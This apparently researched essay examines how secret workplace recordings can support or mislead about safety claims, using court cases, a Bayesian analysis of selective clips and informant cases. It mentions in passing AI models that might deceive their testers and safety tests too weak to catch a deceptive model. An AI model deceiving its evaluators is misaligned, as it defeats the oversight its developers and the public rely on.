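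The experiment was small, and the students only had to say whether the caller "might have said" the words, which is easier to agree to than a firm identification. But an earlier experiment with 190 participants had a similar result. About a third of them confidently heard the suggested words, according to The Conversation, and many kept hearing them after learning that the transcript was wrong.

These results apply to speech that is hard to make out. Listeners would be much less open to suggestion with a clear recording of a video call. However, an employee who posts a muffled clip with subtitles may persuade a large audience that they hear words nobody said. Automatic transcription can also add errors. Koenecke and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that OpenAI's Whisper had invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the transcripts they examined. They tested it in 2023,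 and newer systems may do better, but someone should still check any important passage against the audio before other people read the transcript. If a passage is disputed, a phonetics expert who has not been told what the employee thinks it says should check it.

### Who was steering the conversation

Even clear words can mislead when one speaker knows about the recorder and the others do not. The linguist Roger Shuy spent decades analysing undercover recordings, often for defence lawyers. He listed every topic in a conversation, noted who raised it and looked at how the other person responded. People often say "yeah" or "uh-huh" to show that they are listening, and a jury can mistake this for agreement.

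One of Shuy's first cases concerned T. Cullen Davis, a Texas oil heir accused in 1978 of trying to have a judge murdered. An FBI informant told Davis on tape that he had got the judge killed for him, and Davis could be heard saying "good". But agents had also filmed the meeting. In *Language Crimes* (1993), Shuy wrote that the film showed Davis walking to the back of the car, still talking about something else, while the informant, close to the microphone, spoke about killing. Shuy concluded that the recorder had picked up two separate conversations, and that "good" belonged to the other one. The jury acquitted Davis, but it had heard plenty of other evidence, so Shuy's analysis may not have been decisive.

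The prosecution of the carmaker John DeLorean attracted even more attention. His company was running out of money in 1982 when James Hoffman, a former neighbour who had become a paid government informant, brought him into a supposed cocaine deal. Agents secretly filmed DeLorean in a Los Angeles hotel room with a suitcase of cocaine. Television stations broadcast the footage before the trial, and it looked damning.

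Much of the case depended on earlier conversations. At a meeting that September, Hoffman had told DeLorean he could still back out, and DeLorean had replied that he wanted to go ahead. Prosecutors took this to mean he agreed to a drug deal. Shuy, who analysed the tapes for the defence, argued from what came earlier in the conversation that DeLorean meant going ahead with finding investors for his company. Nobody had recorded the first meeting that summer, so the jury had only Hoffman's word that DeLorean had suggested drugs. The jury acquitted DeLorean of all charges in August 1984. Some jurors said afterwards that the government had not proved its case, while others thought it had entrapped him.

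Shuy's *Creating Language Crimes* (2005) describes several ways the person recording can make an innocent speaker sound guilty. They may bring up an incriminating subject and change it before the other person can answer, restate the other person's words in worse terms, or talk over a denial. An employee could do any of these without meaning to. Suppose she says, "So we're basically hiding the bio result. Anyway, are we still launching on Tuesday?" and her manager says, "Yes." The manager has only confirmed the date, but a ten-second clip would sound like a confession.

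The strongest remarks contain information that the person recording did not supply. If a manager says without prompting that the team cancelled a test on 3 March because it would have delayed the launch, an investigator can check the date and the reason. The remark is also stronger if the manager returns to the subject or explains it to someone else in the room.

Recordings made at AI companies are especially easy to misread out of context because safety staff discuss failure as part of their job. They talk about how a model might deceive its testers, argue positions they do not hold, and make dark jokes. A sentence like "we skipped the bio evals on this one" may be an admission, or it may mean that the team had already tested a nearly identical version and the company's published rules allowed it to rely on those results. To tell which, an outsider would need to ask someone who knows how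 the company develops and numbers its models.

### Entrapment

Entrapment is a defence to a criminal charge. In federal court it applies when the government induced someone to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informant met a man at a doctor's office where both were being treated for drug addiction, and repeatedly asked the man to find him drugs. The man eventually gave in, and the Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the government had created the crime. California's test focuses on police conduct. In *People v. Barraza* (1979), the state's Supreme Court asked whether that conduct would probably have led a normally law-abiding person to commit the offence.

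The entrapment defence does not generally apply when a private person did the persuading without government involvement. An employee who records alone cannot entrap her manager in the legal sense, although a jury may still hold her conduct against her. If the FBI directs her, her conduct counts as the government's.

Entrapment should matter less for safety claims than it did for DeLorean. Most safety claims are about what a company has already done or failed to do, and an insider's questions now can't have caused someone to skip a test last month. A handler could therefore send an insider to ask about the test without inducing a crime. Entrapment becomes a risk when the insider proposes something new, such as deleting the test results, and presses a reluctant manager to agree. The recording would then show how the manager responds to pressure, but little about what the company was doing before.

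### Fake recordings, and real ones that people call fake

AI systems can now imitate a voice convincingly from a short sample, and the leaders of AI companies have given many hours of public interviews. A dishonest employee could therefore make a deepfake (realistic but false audio, images or video made with AI), and a company could claim that a real recording is one.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected recent disputes of this kind for its May 2026 meeting. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a man claimed that his voice in a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The federal court accepted the recording as authentic after hearing from a witness who knew his voice. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, objected that good fakes fool such witnesses. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California court dismissed a lawsuit because the plaintiffs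 had submitted crudely faked video testimony. The judge was also suspicious of their other evidence but said that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine it.

A recording can be false even when it comes from an insider who is cooperating with the authorities. An informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person, and later pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that nobody has established whether AI produced the evidence.

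The committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for such disputes. Anyone who says that AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. If they did, the side offering the item would have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at this second stage.

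Under this rule, an employee might not be able to authenticate a recording of a meeting she attended just by testifying that it is accurate. The committee's reason is that witnesses can mistake a fake for a real recording, which is less of a concern when the witness took part in the conversation and recorded it herself. But the company would probably accuse her of faking the recording, and then her testimony would carry little weight.

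Capra has also suggested a list of facts that could support a challenge, which according to Brinsa includes missing metadata, gaps in custody, the absence of the original file and known use of generative AI tools by the person offering the item. Almost everyone who works at an AI developer uses such tools, so their use alone should count for very little against an insider. A court might disagree. In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's highest court ruled 4–3 that a family court should not have accepted certain videos as authentic, and the majority pointed to the technical skills of a person who had had custody of them.

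The federal rule may never take effect. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges about deepfakes. Of the 931 who replied, only 15 had seen anyone challenge evidence as a deepfake. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided in May that no amendment was needed for now, but kept working on the draft so it would be ready. At the committee's October meeting, Brinsa reports, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI-made images in the future. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. Federal courts therefore still apply the old, low standard.

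The committee has a separate proposal, Rule 707, which it has not advanced either. The rule would cover evidence that AI openly produced, such as a program's comparison of two works of art, and would make the side offering it show that it is reliable, usually through an expert. The rule would not normally apply to an ordinary recording, but it might matter if an employee used AI to identify the speakers and offered the result without an expert.

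False claims that a recording is fake may be the bigger problem for an honest employee. The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it is to deny a real recording, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that Canada's judges have been told neither to accept such a claim just because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario is also drafting rules on deepfakes in civil cases.

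Courts have better protection against false denials than the public does. The draft note to Rule 901(c) says judges can already stop lawyers from calling evidence fake without basis. In a lawsuit, the employee's lawyers can also question under oath everyone who attended the meeting, and check calendar entries and door records. A forensic examiner can inspect the device that made the recording. Lars Daniel, an examiner whose article appears in the committee's materials, thinks this withstands scrutiny better than studying the file alone. An employee who posts an edited clip online and deletes the original loses most of these advantages.

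### Which safety claims speech can test

A genuine recording of a chief executive telling a team to launch without waiting for the safety review proves that the instruction was given, because the words are themselves the decision. But if an engineer is recorded saying that a model is dangerous, the recording proves only that the engineer said so and perhaps believed it. The engineer may be wrong, and testing the model would be a much better way to find out.

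The claims in this table are invented, but resemble ones that AI developers make.

| Safety claim | What a recording could show | What else an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| "We knew of no serious problem at launch." | Leaders discussing the problem beforehand | Proof of the meeting's date, and the report they were discussing |
| "We ran every test in our framework before release." | A manager saying that the team dropped one | Test logs with dates and model versions |
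| "Our safety team can delay a launch." | An executive overruling the team, or telling others not to consult it | Records of other launches |
| "A tenth of our computing power goes to safety research." | An executive refusing the team's requests | Usage records for the whole period |
| "The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon." | What staff believed about the model | Access to the model and new tests |
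| "Our tests would detect a deceptive model." | Staff admitting doubts about the tests | The test designs, the data and an independent attempt to repeat them |

Recordings are most useful for the first three claims, which concern what people knew, intended or decided. The claim about computing power depends on a total that no single conversation can establish. For the last two, even recorded agreement among many experts would be a poor substitute for the data. Anthropic's staff, for example, could sincerely believe that a model is safe because their tests were too easy.

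A recording can still help investigators check technical claims by showing them where to look. A remark that "the March run was much worse" reveals little about the model's abilities, but a regulator that has heard it can ask for the logs from that run. If the logs are missing, the recording also shows that someone at the company knew they had existed.

### How much one remark should change your mind

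Suppose an AI developer promised to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and you think there is a 20% chance it skipped the test. Someone then releases a recording in which a manager appears to admit skipping it. How much should the recording raise your estimate?

The answer depends on how often such remarks occur in each case. Suppose a remark this damning comes up in 30% of relevant meetings if the company skipped the test, because people mention skipping it. If the company ran the test, a joke or a confusing sentence still produces such a remark in 3% of meetings. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

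Among 1,000 companies in this position, each with one randomly chosen meeting recorded, 200 would have skipped the test, and 60 of their recordings would contain the remark. The other 800 would have run the test, and 24 of their recordings would contain it too. So 60 of the 84 recordings with the remark would come from companies that skipped the test. The remark therefore raises the probability that a company skipped the test from 20% to about 71%. A recording without the remark lowers it only to about 15%, because most meetings at companies that skipped the test don't contain the remark either.

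Now suppose the employee recorded 40 meetings and released only the worst. If the company skipped the test, at least one of the 40 will almost certainly contain a damning remark. If it ran the test, the chance of at least one is still about 70%, because the chance of none is 0.97^40, or about 30%. Hearing the remark therefore raises the probability that the company skipped the test from 20% to only about 26%, even though the clip may be identical to the one in the first example.

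Steering the conversation weakens the evidence in a similar way. Suppose that leading questions produce a damning remark in 50% of meetings at a company that skipped the test and 15% at one that ran it. The employee is now more likely to record such a remark, but it raises the probability that the company skipped the test to only about 45%.

Releasing all 40 recordings would be far more informative, because listeners could count the remarks. They should hear about 12 if the company skipped the test and about one if it ran the test.

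| What listeners learn | Probability that the company skipped the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One random meeting contains the remark | 71% |
| One random meeting does not contain it | 15% |
| The worst of 40 meetings contains it | 26% |
| Exactly 4 of 40 meetings contain it | 2% |
| Exactly 5 of 40 meetings contain it | 22% |
| Exactly 6 of 40 meetings contain it | 79% |

The sharp jumps at the bottom of the table are suspect because all the results for 40 meetings assume that the meetings are independent, so that a remark in one doesn't make a remark in another more likely. Real meetings involve the same people. At a company that ran every test, one sarcastic manager could make the same joke six times, and the six remarks would then be little stronger evidence than one. An investigator could notice this from the full set of recordings, but not from the worst clip alone.

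## Employees who secretly recorded: ADM, the Vogtle nuclear plant and the New York Fed

Mark Whitacre, Allen Mosbaugh and Carmen Segarra each secretly recorded their colleagues, and investigators, courts or reporters later examined the recordings. Whitacre recorded for the FBI, while the other two started on their own. Only Mosbaugh, a manager at the Vogtle nuclear plant, was checking what his employer said about safety equipment, so his case is the closest match to that of an AI employee who doubts a system card.

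### ADM: a dishonest informant and reliable tapes

In 1991 Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), a crop-processing company in Illinois, began making lysine, an amino acid that farmers feed to chickens and pigs. Until then, three Japanese and Korean companies had dominated the market and at times fixed the price at up to $3 a pound. ADM's plant, the largest in the world, helped start a price war that drove the price down to about 70 cents. In June 1992 Whitacre and another ADM executive, Terrance Wilson, met two of the rivals in Mexico City and agreed with them to raise prices. Within months the price was $1.05.

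The producers invented a trade association as cover for their meetings, and for one in Paris that October they wrote a fake agenda that included animal rights and the environment. *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's ruling on two ADM executives' appeal, describes what the producers actually discussed.

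Whitacre, a biochemist, had become president of an ADM division at 32. In 1992 he began stealing from the company through fake invoices, and he took at least $9 million in all. To cover this up, he claimed that a Japanese engineer had offered to name a saboteur in the lysine plant for $10 million. ADM's chief executive believed him and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI. An FBI agent, Brian Shepard, asked to tap Whitacre's home phone to record the next demand. Whitacre knew no such call would come, so he admitted the hoax and, to save himself, agreed to help the FBI investigate price fixing. He did not mention the thefts, and he went on stealing.

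He recorded for the FBI for two and a half years and made between 120 and 130 tapes. Agents met him more than 150 times, and Justice Department lawyers regularly helped review the recordings. The FBI also filmed some of the producers' meetings, with agents posing as hotel staff.

The most damaging footage came from a meeting in Irvine, California, in October 1993. Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, threatened to flood the market unless the Japanese producer Ajinomoto accepted a deal on how much each company would sell. The two sides then reached a deal. Andreas also explained how ADM kept its sales agents from undercutting the agreed price.

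By the 1998 trial, nobody could have presented Whitacre as an honest man. He had lied to the FBI, failed polygraph tests and told his gardener about his undercover work. He had imagined becoming president of ADM once the investigation brought down his superiors. He had accused Shepard of ordering him to destroy tapes that helped the defendants, then withdrawn the accusation under oath.

The defence argued that a man like Whitacre must have avoided recording innocent conversations. It could point to his 114 phone calls to Ajinomoto and another producer, 80 of which were neither recorded nor documented. The trial judge thought the FBI's failure to follow its own rules came close to gross negligence, but let the jury hear the tapes.

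The appeals court agreed with her. It wrote that Whitacre had "lied, cheated, stole and then lied some more", but could not see how this affected the accuracy of his recorder. The jurors did not have to believe anything he said, and he refused to testify. Other people at the meetings confirmed that the recordings were accurate, and the defence could cross-examine them. A tape expert found that Whitacre had reused some tapes but that nobody had altered the surviving conversations.

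Prosecutors also had documents. When the FBI raided ADM in June 1995, Ajinomoto began destroying its files in Tokyo, but one of its executives had overlooked some papers at his home and later gave them to the FBI. They included reports of the meetings in Mexico City and Paris, which took place before Whitacre began cooperating. The reports therefore filled a gap in the recordings and showed that the conspiracy began before the FBI was involved.

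The 80 missing calls are still troubling. The court rejected the defence's argument because the defendants had no evidence that any of the calls would have helped them, only an assumption based on Whitacre's character. That ruling made the tapes admissible but did not establish what the missing calls contained. The gap probably made little difference in this case, because the agreement was itself the crime and no number of innocent calls would have excused the meeting in Irvine. An employee trying to prove that executives routinely ignore their safety team would be in a weaker position, because that claim also depends on the conversations she did not record.

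The ruling also clarifies how closely the government must supervise an insider for the federal exemption for people acting under colour of law to apply. The court considered whether the government had asked for or authorised the recordings for use in an investigation, and whether it had kept track of the work. It relied partly on *Obron Atlantic Corp. v. Barr* (1993), another price-fixing case, in which an executive used his own equipment, chose which calls to record and sometimes kept the tapes for months before handing them over. An insider can therefore qualify for the exemption even if the government's supervision is careless.

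ADM pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid a $100 million fine, then a record for a criminal antitrust case. The jury convicted Andreas, Wilson and Whitacre. Andreas and Wilson each received two years in prison, and the appeals court ruled that their sentences should have been longer.

Whitacre fared far worse. He lost his immunity from prosecution because of his thefts, and he was sentenced to nine years for fraud and related crimes, followed by another 20 months for price fixing. He spent more than eight years in prison. Those sentences punished his own crimes, so they are weak evidence of what an honest informant should expect, but they do show that helping the FBI will not protect an insider who hides something from it.

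### Vogtle: checking what a company told its safety regulator

In March 1990 the Vogtle nuclear plant near Augusta, Georgia, lost all electrical power. The plant had diesel generators for such emergencies, but for a time the staff could not keep the one they needed running, and the reactor heated up to an unsafe degree. Georgia Power, which ran the plant, declared a site area emergency.

Before restarting the reactor, the company had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety regulator, that it could operate safely. On 9 April its managers gave a presentation at the NRC's regional office and sent a letter. The NRC, which had specifically asked about the generators' reliability, allowed the restart soon afterwards. An AI developer does something similar when it describes, before releasing a model, how well the model's safeguards performed in testing.

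Mosbaugh was a senior manager at Vogtle. The Labor Secretary's ruling on his dismissal, enclosed with the NRC's *Department of Labor Case Nos. 91-ERA-01 and 91-ERA-11* (1995), describes how he came to record his colleagues. In early 1990, he had anonymously told the NRC that other managers were deliberately breaking its technical rules. After the NRC began investigating, the plant's general manager, George Bockhold, told him that if he could not conform to company standards, he needed to get out.

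Mosbaugh thought his notes and memory would not be enough to prove the violations. He read a legal opinion written for Georgia Power, which advised that a participant could lawfully record a conversation in Georgia without telling the others. He then began recording selected conversations he took part in. After the accident, Mosbaugh understood a manager's remark at a staff meeting as encouraging people to be lax about safety rules that might delay the restart, and he began recording more.

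He also checked the company's statements against the plant's data. When he reviewed the letter about the restart, he suspected it misstated how reliable the generators were. He obtained data confirming that they had failed and reported the false statements to his managers. He found the same false information in a draft of the company's formal report on the accident and warned the managers responsible, but they left it in the version they sent to the NRC. Mosbaugh then wrote to Bockhold again, enclosing the data.

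In June 1990 the NRC gave Mosbaugh confidential status and asked him to help investigate whether the company had lied to it. One of its investigators later asked him to wear a hidden recorder at the plant. He eventually declined, without telling the investigator that he was already recording. He could have had the regulator's backing for his recording, which would have mattered a great deal when the company found out.

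A few months later, Georgia Power's lawyers questioned Mosbaugh under oath in an earlier whistleblower case, and he disclosed the tapes. The company suspended him with pay, then fired him 30 days later, on 11 October 1990, for secretly recording at the plant. He gave the NRC 277 tapes at its request, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Mosbaugh v. Georgia Power Co* (1992), the first decision in his case.

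#### What the NRC concluded

The investigation took more than three years. In December 1993 the NRC gave Georgia Power copies of 45 tapes about the generators. NRC investigators had concluded that on 9 April 1990 the general manager "deliberately presented incomplete and inaccurate information" about the generator tests, according to the agency's summary of their report.

The generator data alone could show that the company's statements were wrong, but the tapes helped to establish who had discussed them. For example, one allegation was that the company's written answers left out senior executives who took part in a call on 19 April, the day it submitted its report on the accident. Mosbaugh had recorded the call, so investigators could check who was on it.

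It was harder to tell whether anyone had meant to mislead the regulator. A separate group of NRC staff reviewed the same evidence and compared its conclusions with the investigators'. Its published analysis attributed "performance failures" to Bockhold, including over later submissions, which is a much milder description than deliberate deception. Even with hours of recordings, officials could disagree about whether a manager had lied or had been careless with the numbers.

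The NRC could act without resolving this question, because companies that run nuclear plants have a legal duty to give the regulator complete and accurate information, and they can breach it without intending to deceive anyone. In May 1994, the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* proposed fining Georgia Power $200,000, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in annual revenue. The NRC press release cited five violations and "repeated failures of company management to provide complete and accurate information". After Georgia Power replied twice, the NRC's *Modified Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* left the proposed amount unchanged.

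An employee of an AI developer with similar tapes might find it harder to get a result. Many safety claims are made to the public rather than to a regulator, and a fraud case over a false one would depend on the same question that divided the NRC's staff.

#### Whether the taping was protected

Mosbaugh complained to the Labor Department that Georgia Power had retaliated against him. The Energy Reorganization Act bars nuclear employers from punishing employees for raising safety concerns. The administrative law judge, Robert Glennon, recommended in 1992 that the department dismiss the complaint. In his view, even if the recording had been protected at first, it lost that protection because it went on for so long and covered so much. He saw no good reason for Mosbaugh to continue once the NRC was investigating.

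The Secretary of Labor rejected this recommendation on 20 November 1995. He accepted the judge's findings of fact but drew different conclusions. He ruled that Mosbaugh's "lawful tape recordings" were a way of gathering evidence for a nuclear safety complaint, and compared them to taking notes or photographs. He thought it was not unreasonable for Mosbaugh to continue recording, given that the NRC had asked him to make secret recordings during the same period.

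Georgia Power's best argument was that people in a nuclear plant have to speak openly about safety problems and would not do so with a manager who might be recording them. The Secretary noted that nobody had known about the tapes until Mosbaugh was asked about them under oath, and that the company had then announced them to all its employees. Mosbaugh had kept the tapes in a locked safe and given them only to the NRC. Georgia Power's president testified that he would not have fired Mosbaugh for recording at the NRC's request. He drew this distinction because one of the company's accountants had secretly recorded conversations for a tax investigation. The Secretary reasoned that colleagues would have been just as wary of Mosbaugh if the NRC had directed him to record, so their wariness could not justify firing him.

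This reply shows that the company's position was inconsistent, but not that the recordings were harmless. The Secretary also claimed that colleagues would have been equally reluctant to talk to Mosbaugh if they had known him only as a whistleblower. That seems doubtful, because many people who would accept a colleague reporting a faulty generator would be upset to learn that he had also recorded seven months of their conversations.

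The Secretary ordered Georgia Power to give Mosbaugh his job back, or a similar one, with back pay, interest and lost benefits. He also awarded compensation for distress and legal costs, and sent the case back to the judge to work out the amounts. He rejected Mosbaugh's complaints about a mediocre performance rating and the loss of his company car because the company had shown ordinary reasons for both.

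By the 1992 hearing, Mosbaugh had been unemployed for a year and a half, despite applying to nuclear plants he knew were hiring. He testified that the dismissal had destroyed his professional reputation and caused him headaches and family problems. He had also spent his children's college savings on lawyers. The ruling in his favour came more than five years after he was fired.

In December 1995 the NRC told Georgia Power that the firing was an apparent violation of NRC rules and asked how the company would keep it from discouraging others. Georgia Power denied the violation and called the Secretary's decision legally wrong. In another filing, it alleged that Mosbaugh had deliberately caused several violations of NRC rules over four months and had misled the Labor Department. It cited 76 of his own two-hour cassettes, among other documents. Someone who records nearly everything also records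 their own mistakes, and an employer's lawyers can search the recordings for them.

The ruling is encouraging for employees who want to test a safety claim, but an engineer in San Francisco should not rely on it. The Secretary repeatedly described the recordings as lawful, and in California the same recordings would usually have been a crime.

### The New York Fed: a recorded argument about a policy

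The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders were under pressure to show that its examiners could stand up to those banks. In October 2011 it hired Segarra, a lawyer who had worked at several major banks, to examine how Goldman Sachs handled conflicts of interest. ProPublica reported that Goldman was already facing criticism for advising clients on both sides of several multibillion-dollar deals.

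Segarra's account of what followed appears in *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), federal judge Ronnie Abrams's opinion in her lawsuit. Segarra said Goldman told examiners in December 2011 that it had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. In March 2012, by her account, the Fed's legal and compliance specialists agreed that Goldman fell short of the Fed's guidance. But in May two officials who managed the relationship with Goldman, Michael Silva and Michael Koh, told her the finding was not credible and pressed her to change it. She refused, and the New York Fed fired her three days later, after about seven months in the job. A judge has to assume at that stage of a lawsuit that such allegations are true, so the opinion does not establish that they are.

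Segarra bought a small recorder and, without being asked, recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. New York law allows a participant in a conversation to record it. In September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published a joint investigation based on the recordings.

In one recording, Silva described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". Examiners discussed how hard to press Goldman about it, and some worried about discouraging Goldman from being open with them. In another recording, Silva tried to persuade Segarra that she could not say Goldman had no policy, because it had a code of conduct. She told him she could not agree.

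The New York Fed denied that it was too soft on banks and said it had fired Segarra over her performance. Its lawyers had already argued in court that the "nonexistent" policies were available on Goldman's public website, the Lincoln Daily News reported. Segarra knew that Goldman had a patchwork of policies, but she found that they did not meet the Fed's expectations for a bank that size.

The recordings therefore prove that a supervisor pressed an examiner to change her conclusion, but not that her conclusion was right. Checking that would require comparing Goldman's documents with the Fed's guidance. William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, told the Senate that a committee including senior Fed officials had reviewed her finding and overturned it, according to ProPublica. The reversal could have been a sensible second opinion or another example of the deference she was complaining about.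 Silva's taped remarks fit either explanation. A similar dispute could easily arise at an AI developer if employees disagreed about whether a handful of tests satisfied the company's safety framework.

Selection is also a bigger problem here than it was at ADM. The New York Fed's critics made a claim about its culture, and the broadcast used roughly an hour of material to support it. Other examiners may have challenged Goldman firmly in the remaining 45 hours, or in meetings that Segarra did not attend.

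#### Why her lawsuit failed

Segarra sued the New York Fed and three of its officials in October 2013. Judge Abrams dismissed the case in April 2014, five months before the recordings became public, so they did not influence the ruling.

The federal law that Segarra relied on protects bank examiners who provide information about a possible violation of a "law or regulation". She said she had lost her job for finding that Goldman did not comply with a Federal Reserve letter called SR 08-08. The judge looked at three things to decide whether the letter counted as a regulation:

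- It said what banks "should" do, never what they "must" do.
- The Fed had not put it through the public comment process required for binding rules.
- It did not appear in the official code of federal regulations.

The judge concluded that the letter was only advice, so reporting a breach of it was not protected. She expressed no opinion on whether Goldman had complied with it. Segarra had also said that she was fired for refusing to change her findings, but the judge ruled that refusing to alter information is not the same as providing it.

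Segarra's lawyer argued at the hearing that the examination had uncovered breaches of other laws. The complaint listed more than 15 legal provisions that Goldman had allegedly violated, but it did not say that Segarra was fired for reporting those violations. The judge refused to let her amend it.

The day before the hearing, Judge Abrams disclosed that her husband, a lawyer, was advising Goldman, and offered to step aside. Segarra's lawyer declined, but a week after the hearing he asked for more details about the husband's work. She refused and said that the timing suggested "judge-shopping". A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit in 2015.

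For people at AI companies, the ruling on SR 08-08 is probably the most worrying part of the case. Many safety commitments are also promises or guidance rather than binding rules. Even an employee with a clear recording of executives breaking such a commitment could have no protection under a law worded like this one.

Publishing the tapes achieved more than the lawsuit did. Senators questioned Dudley about them at a hearing that November, and Goldman tightened its rules on conflicts of interest. Segarra did not get her job back. In 2018 she published a memoir, *Noncompliant*.

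### Google and Meta: recordings that went straight to the public

Project Veritas filmed Jen Gennai in a restaurant in 2019, with no insider or investigation involved. In the edited version it published, she argued that breaking up Google would make it harder to prevent another "Trump situation". Project Veritas presented this as evidence that Google meant to influence the 2020 election, and Senator Ted Cruz raised it at a hearing the next day. Gennai replied that she had used imprecise language while describing efforts to stop foreign interference like that seen in 2016.

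The video is much weaker evidence than the ADM or Vogtle tapes. Gennai was not making a decision or giving an instruction, and she said she was describing the work of a team she had already left. No investigator compared her remarks with Google's records, and viewers could not hear what the editors had cut. Google's internal documents would have been a far better place to look for any such plan.

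The Meta recording is from a real company meeting on 30 April 2026, at which Mark Zuckerberg spoke to all staff. More Perfect Union, a media group that covers labour issues, posted the audio on 19 May, and Common Dreams reproduces the post. Zuckerberg says that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's models can therefore learn coding from its engineers more quickly than competitors' models can learn it. Meta was recording employees' keystrokes for this purpose under its Model Capability Initiative. The press had reported on the programme in April, but Zuckerberg explained it in terms that Meta had not used publicly, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*.

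Nobody has publicly said who made the recording. Soon after it appeared, Adepu noted in *Zuckerberg’s Leaked Audio Surfaces, Meta Faces Fresh Scrutiny Over Employee Monitoring* that nobody had independently verified it and that Meta had not commented. But a fake would have been risky to publish, because thousands of people had been invited to the meeting and could have exposed it.

A large audience also makes the person recording harder to identify. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta warned staff in January 2025 that it would fire leakers, and that someone promptly leaked the warning. The leaks have continued, and Reuters heard a recording of another meeting, on 2 July 2026, at which Zuckerberg admitted that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected (Paul and Rozen, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*).

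However, executives who expect leaks choose their words carefully. Zuckerberg complained in 2025 that everything he says leaks, so he is unlikely to tell the whole company that he hid a dangerous test result. In the April recording, he did assure staff that "no human is looking at or watching" what they do on their computers. The audio is good evidence that he said this, but an investigator would need the logs of who opened the data to check whether it was true.

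## How informants are found out and harmed

Georgia Power learned about Mosbaugh's tapes when its lawyers questioned him under oath, and he lost his job. In drug investigations, informants who are exposed can be killed. The best-documented cases come from these investigations because a killing usually leads to a trial, inquiry or lawsuit that reveals how the police ran the operation. These cases show how suspects identify informants but not how often, because operations that end without incident are rarely investigated.

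### The death of Rachel Hoffman

Rachel Hoffman, a 23-year-old graduate of Florida State University, sold small amounts of marijuana in Tallahassee. She was already in a drug court programme, in which a judge supervises treatment, when police searched her apartment on 15 April 2008. They found five ounces of marijuana, six ecstasy pills and three Valium pills. According to HuffPost's *Lethal Sting* (2026), officer Ryan Pender told her that she could get four years in prison for the drugs, but that he could forget about them if she wore a wire to a drug deal. Hoffman had once spent three days in jail and had told her father she never wanted to go back.

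The Tampa Bay Times (2008) reported that the police did not tell prosecutors or Hoffman's lawyer about the arrangement. Hoffman told her mother, who urged her not to do it. In an interview replayed by The Intercept, her mother recalled that Hoffman had asked her not to tell Hoffman's father and lawyer or the drug court, because Hoffman expected to get her charges dropped.

On 7 May the police sent her alone, with about $13,000, to buy 1,500 ecstasy pills, two and a half ounces of cocaine and a semi-automatic handgun. She had never fired a handgun or handled large quantities of drugs. Hayes (2008), who spoke to her friends and family, thought the order was so out of character that the dealers had almost certainly seen through it. The Tampa Bay Times also suggested that the order could have made them suspicious enough to move the meeting.

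The family of one of the men later convicted of Hoffman's murder gave the journalist Sarah Stillman another explanation, saying that the men had never planned to sell her anything and only wanted to rob her. If so, the size of the order may have mattered mainly because it meant she would be carrying so much cash.

The operation had several safeguards, which Stillman described in NPR's *Use Of Confidential Informants Mostly Unregulated* (2012), and they all failed. In their haste, officers put the recording device in Hoffman's purse, against normal procedure. The men changed the location several times, and she followed their directions. The Drug Enforcement Administration had offered a surveillance plane, but the final meeting place was under thick tree cover. Her wire also failed that night, according to Nieman Reports, and the police lost track of her. Searchers found her body two days later.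 The killers had shot her five times with the gun she was supposed to buy.

No outside witness saw Hoffman's killing, so the common claim that the wire got her killed is unconfirmed. Stillman understood that the men took her purse, found the wire and shot her, but robbers might also have killed her simply because she could identify them.

A grand jury indicted Andrea Green and Deneilo Bradshaw for first-degree murder, and both are now serving life sentences. The jurors also criticised the police, calling the decision to use Hoffman as an informant unconscionable and saying that police should never send an informant alone to buy a firearm (Call, 2008, *Murder Indictments in Hoffman Case*). The lieutenant who approved the operation had been the subject of four earlier internal investigations since 1999, one of them involving another informant (Clark, 2008, *Lieutenant who OK'd Hoffman drug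 buy has 'sustained' investigation on record*). In 2012 the city agreed to pay Hoffman's parents $2.6 million.

### What Rachel's Law changed

When Hoffman died, Florida had no statewide standards for using informants. Her parents campaigned for a law, and Rachel's Law took effect on 1 July 2009. Florida Senate's *Confidential informants* (2014) gives the text. A police agency that uses informants must:

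- tell a potential informant that it cannot promise leniency in return for their help
- let them consult a lawyer before agreeing, if they ask
- consider their age, maturity and drug use, any court-supervised treatment, and the risk of physical harm to them and their family
- train the officers involved, and give safety the highest priority in operational decisions
- check periodically that officers follow the rules.

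Some of these rules directly address what went wrong in Hoffman's case. An officer would have had to tell her that he could not promise to make her charges disappear. The department would have had to take her drug court programme into account, though it could still have decided to use her. The lawyer rule might not have helped, because it applies only if the informant asks, and Hoffman did not want her lawyer to know.

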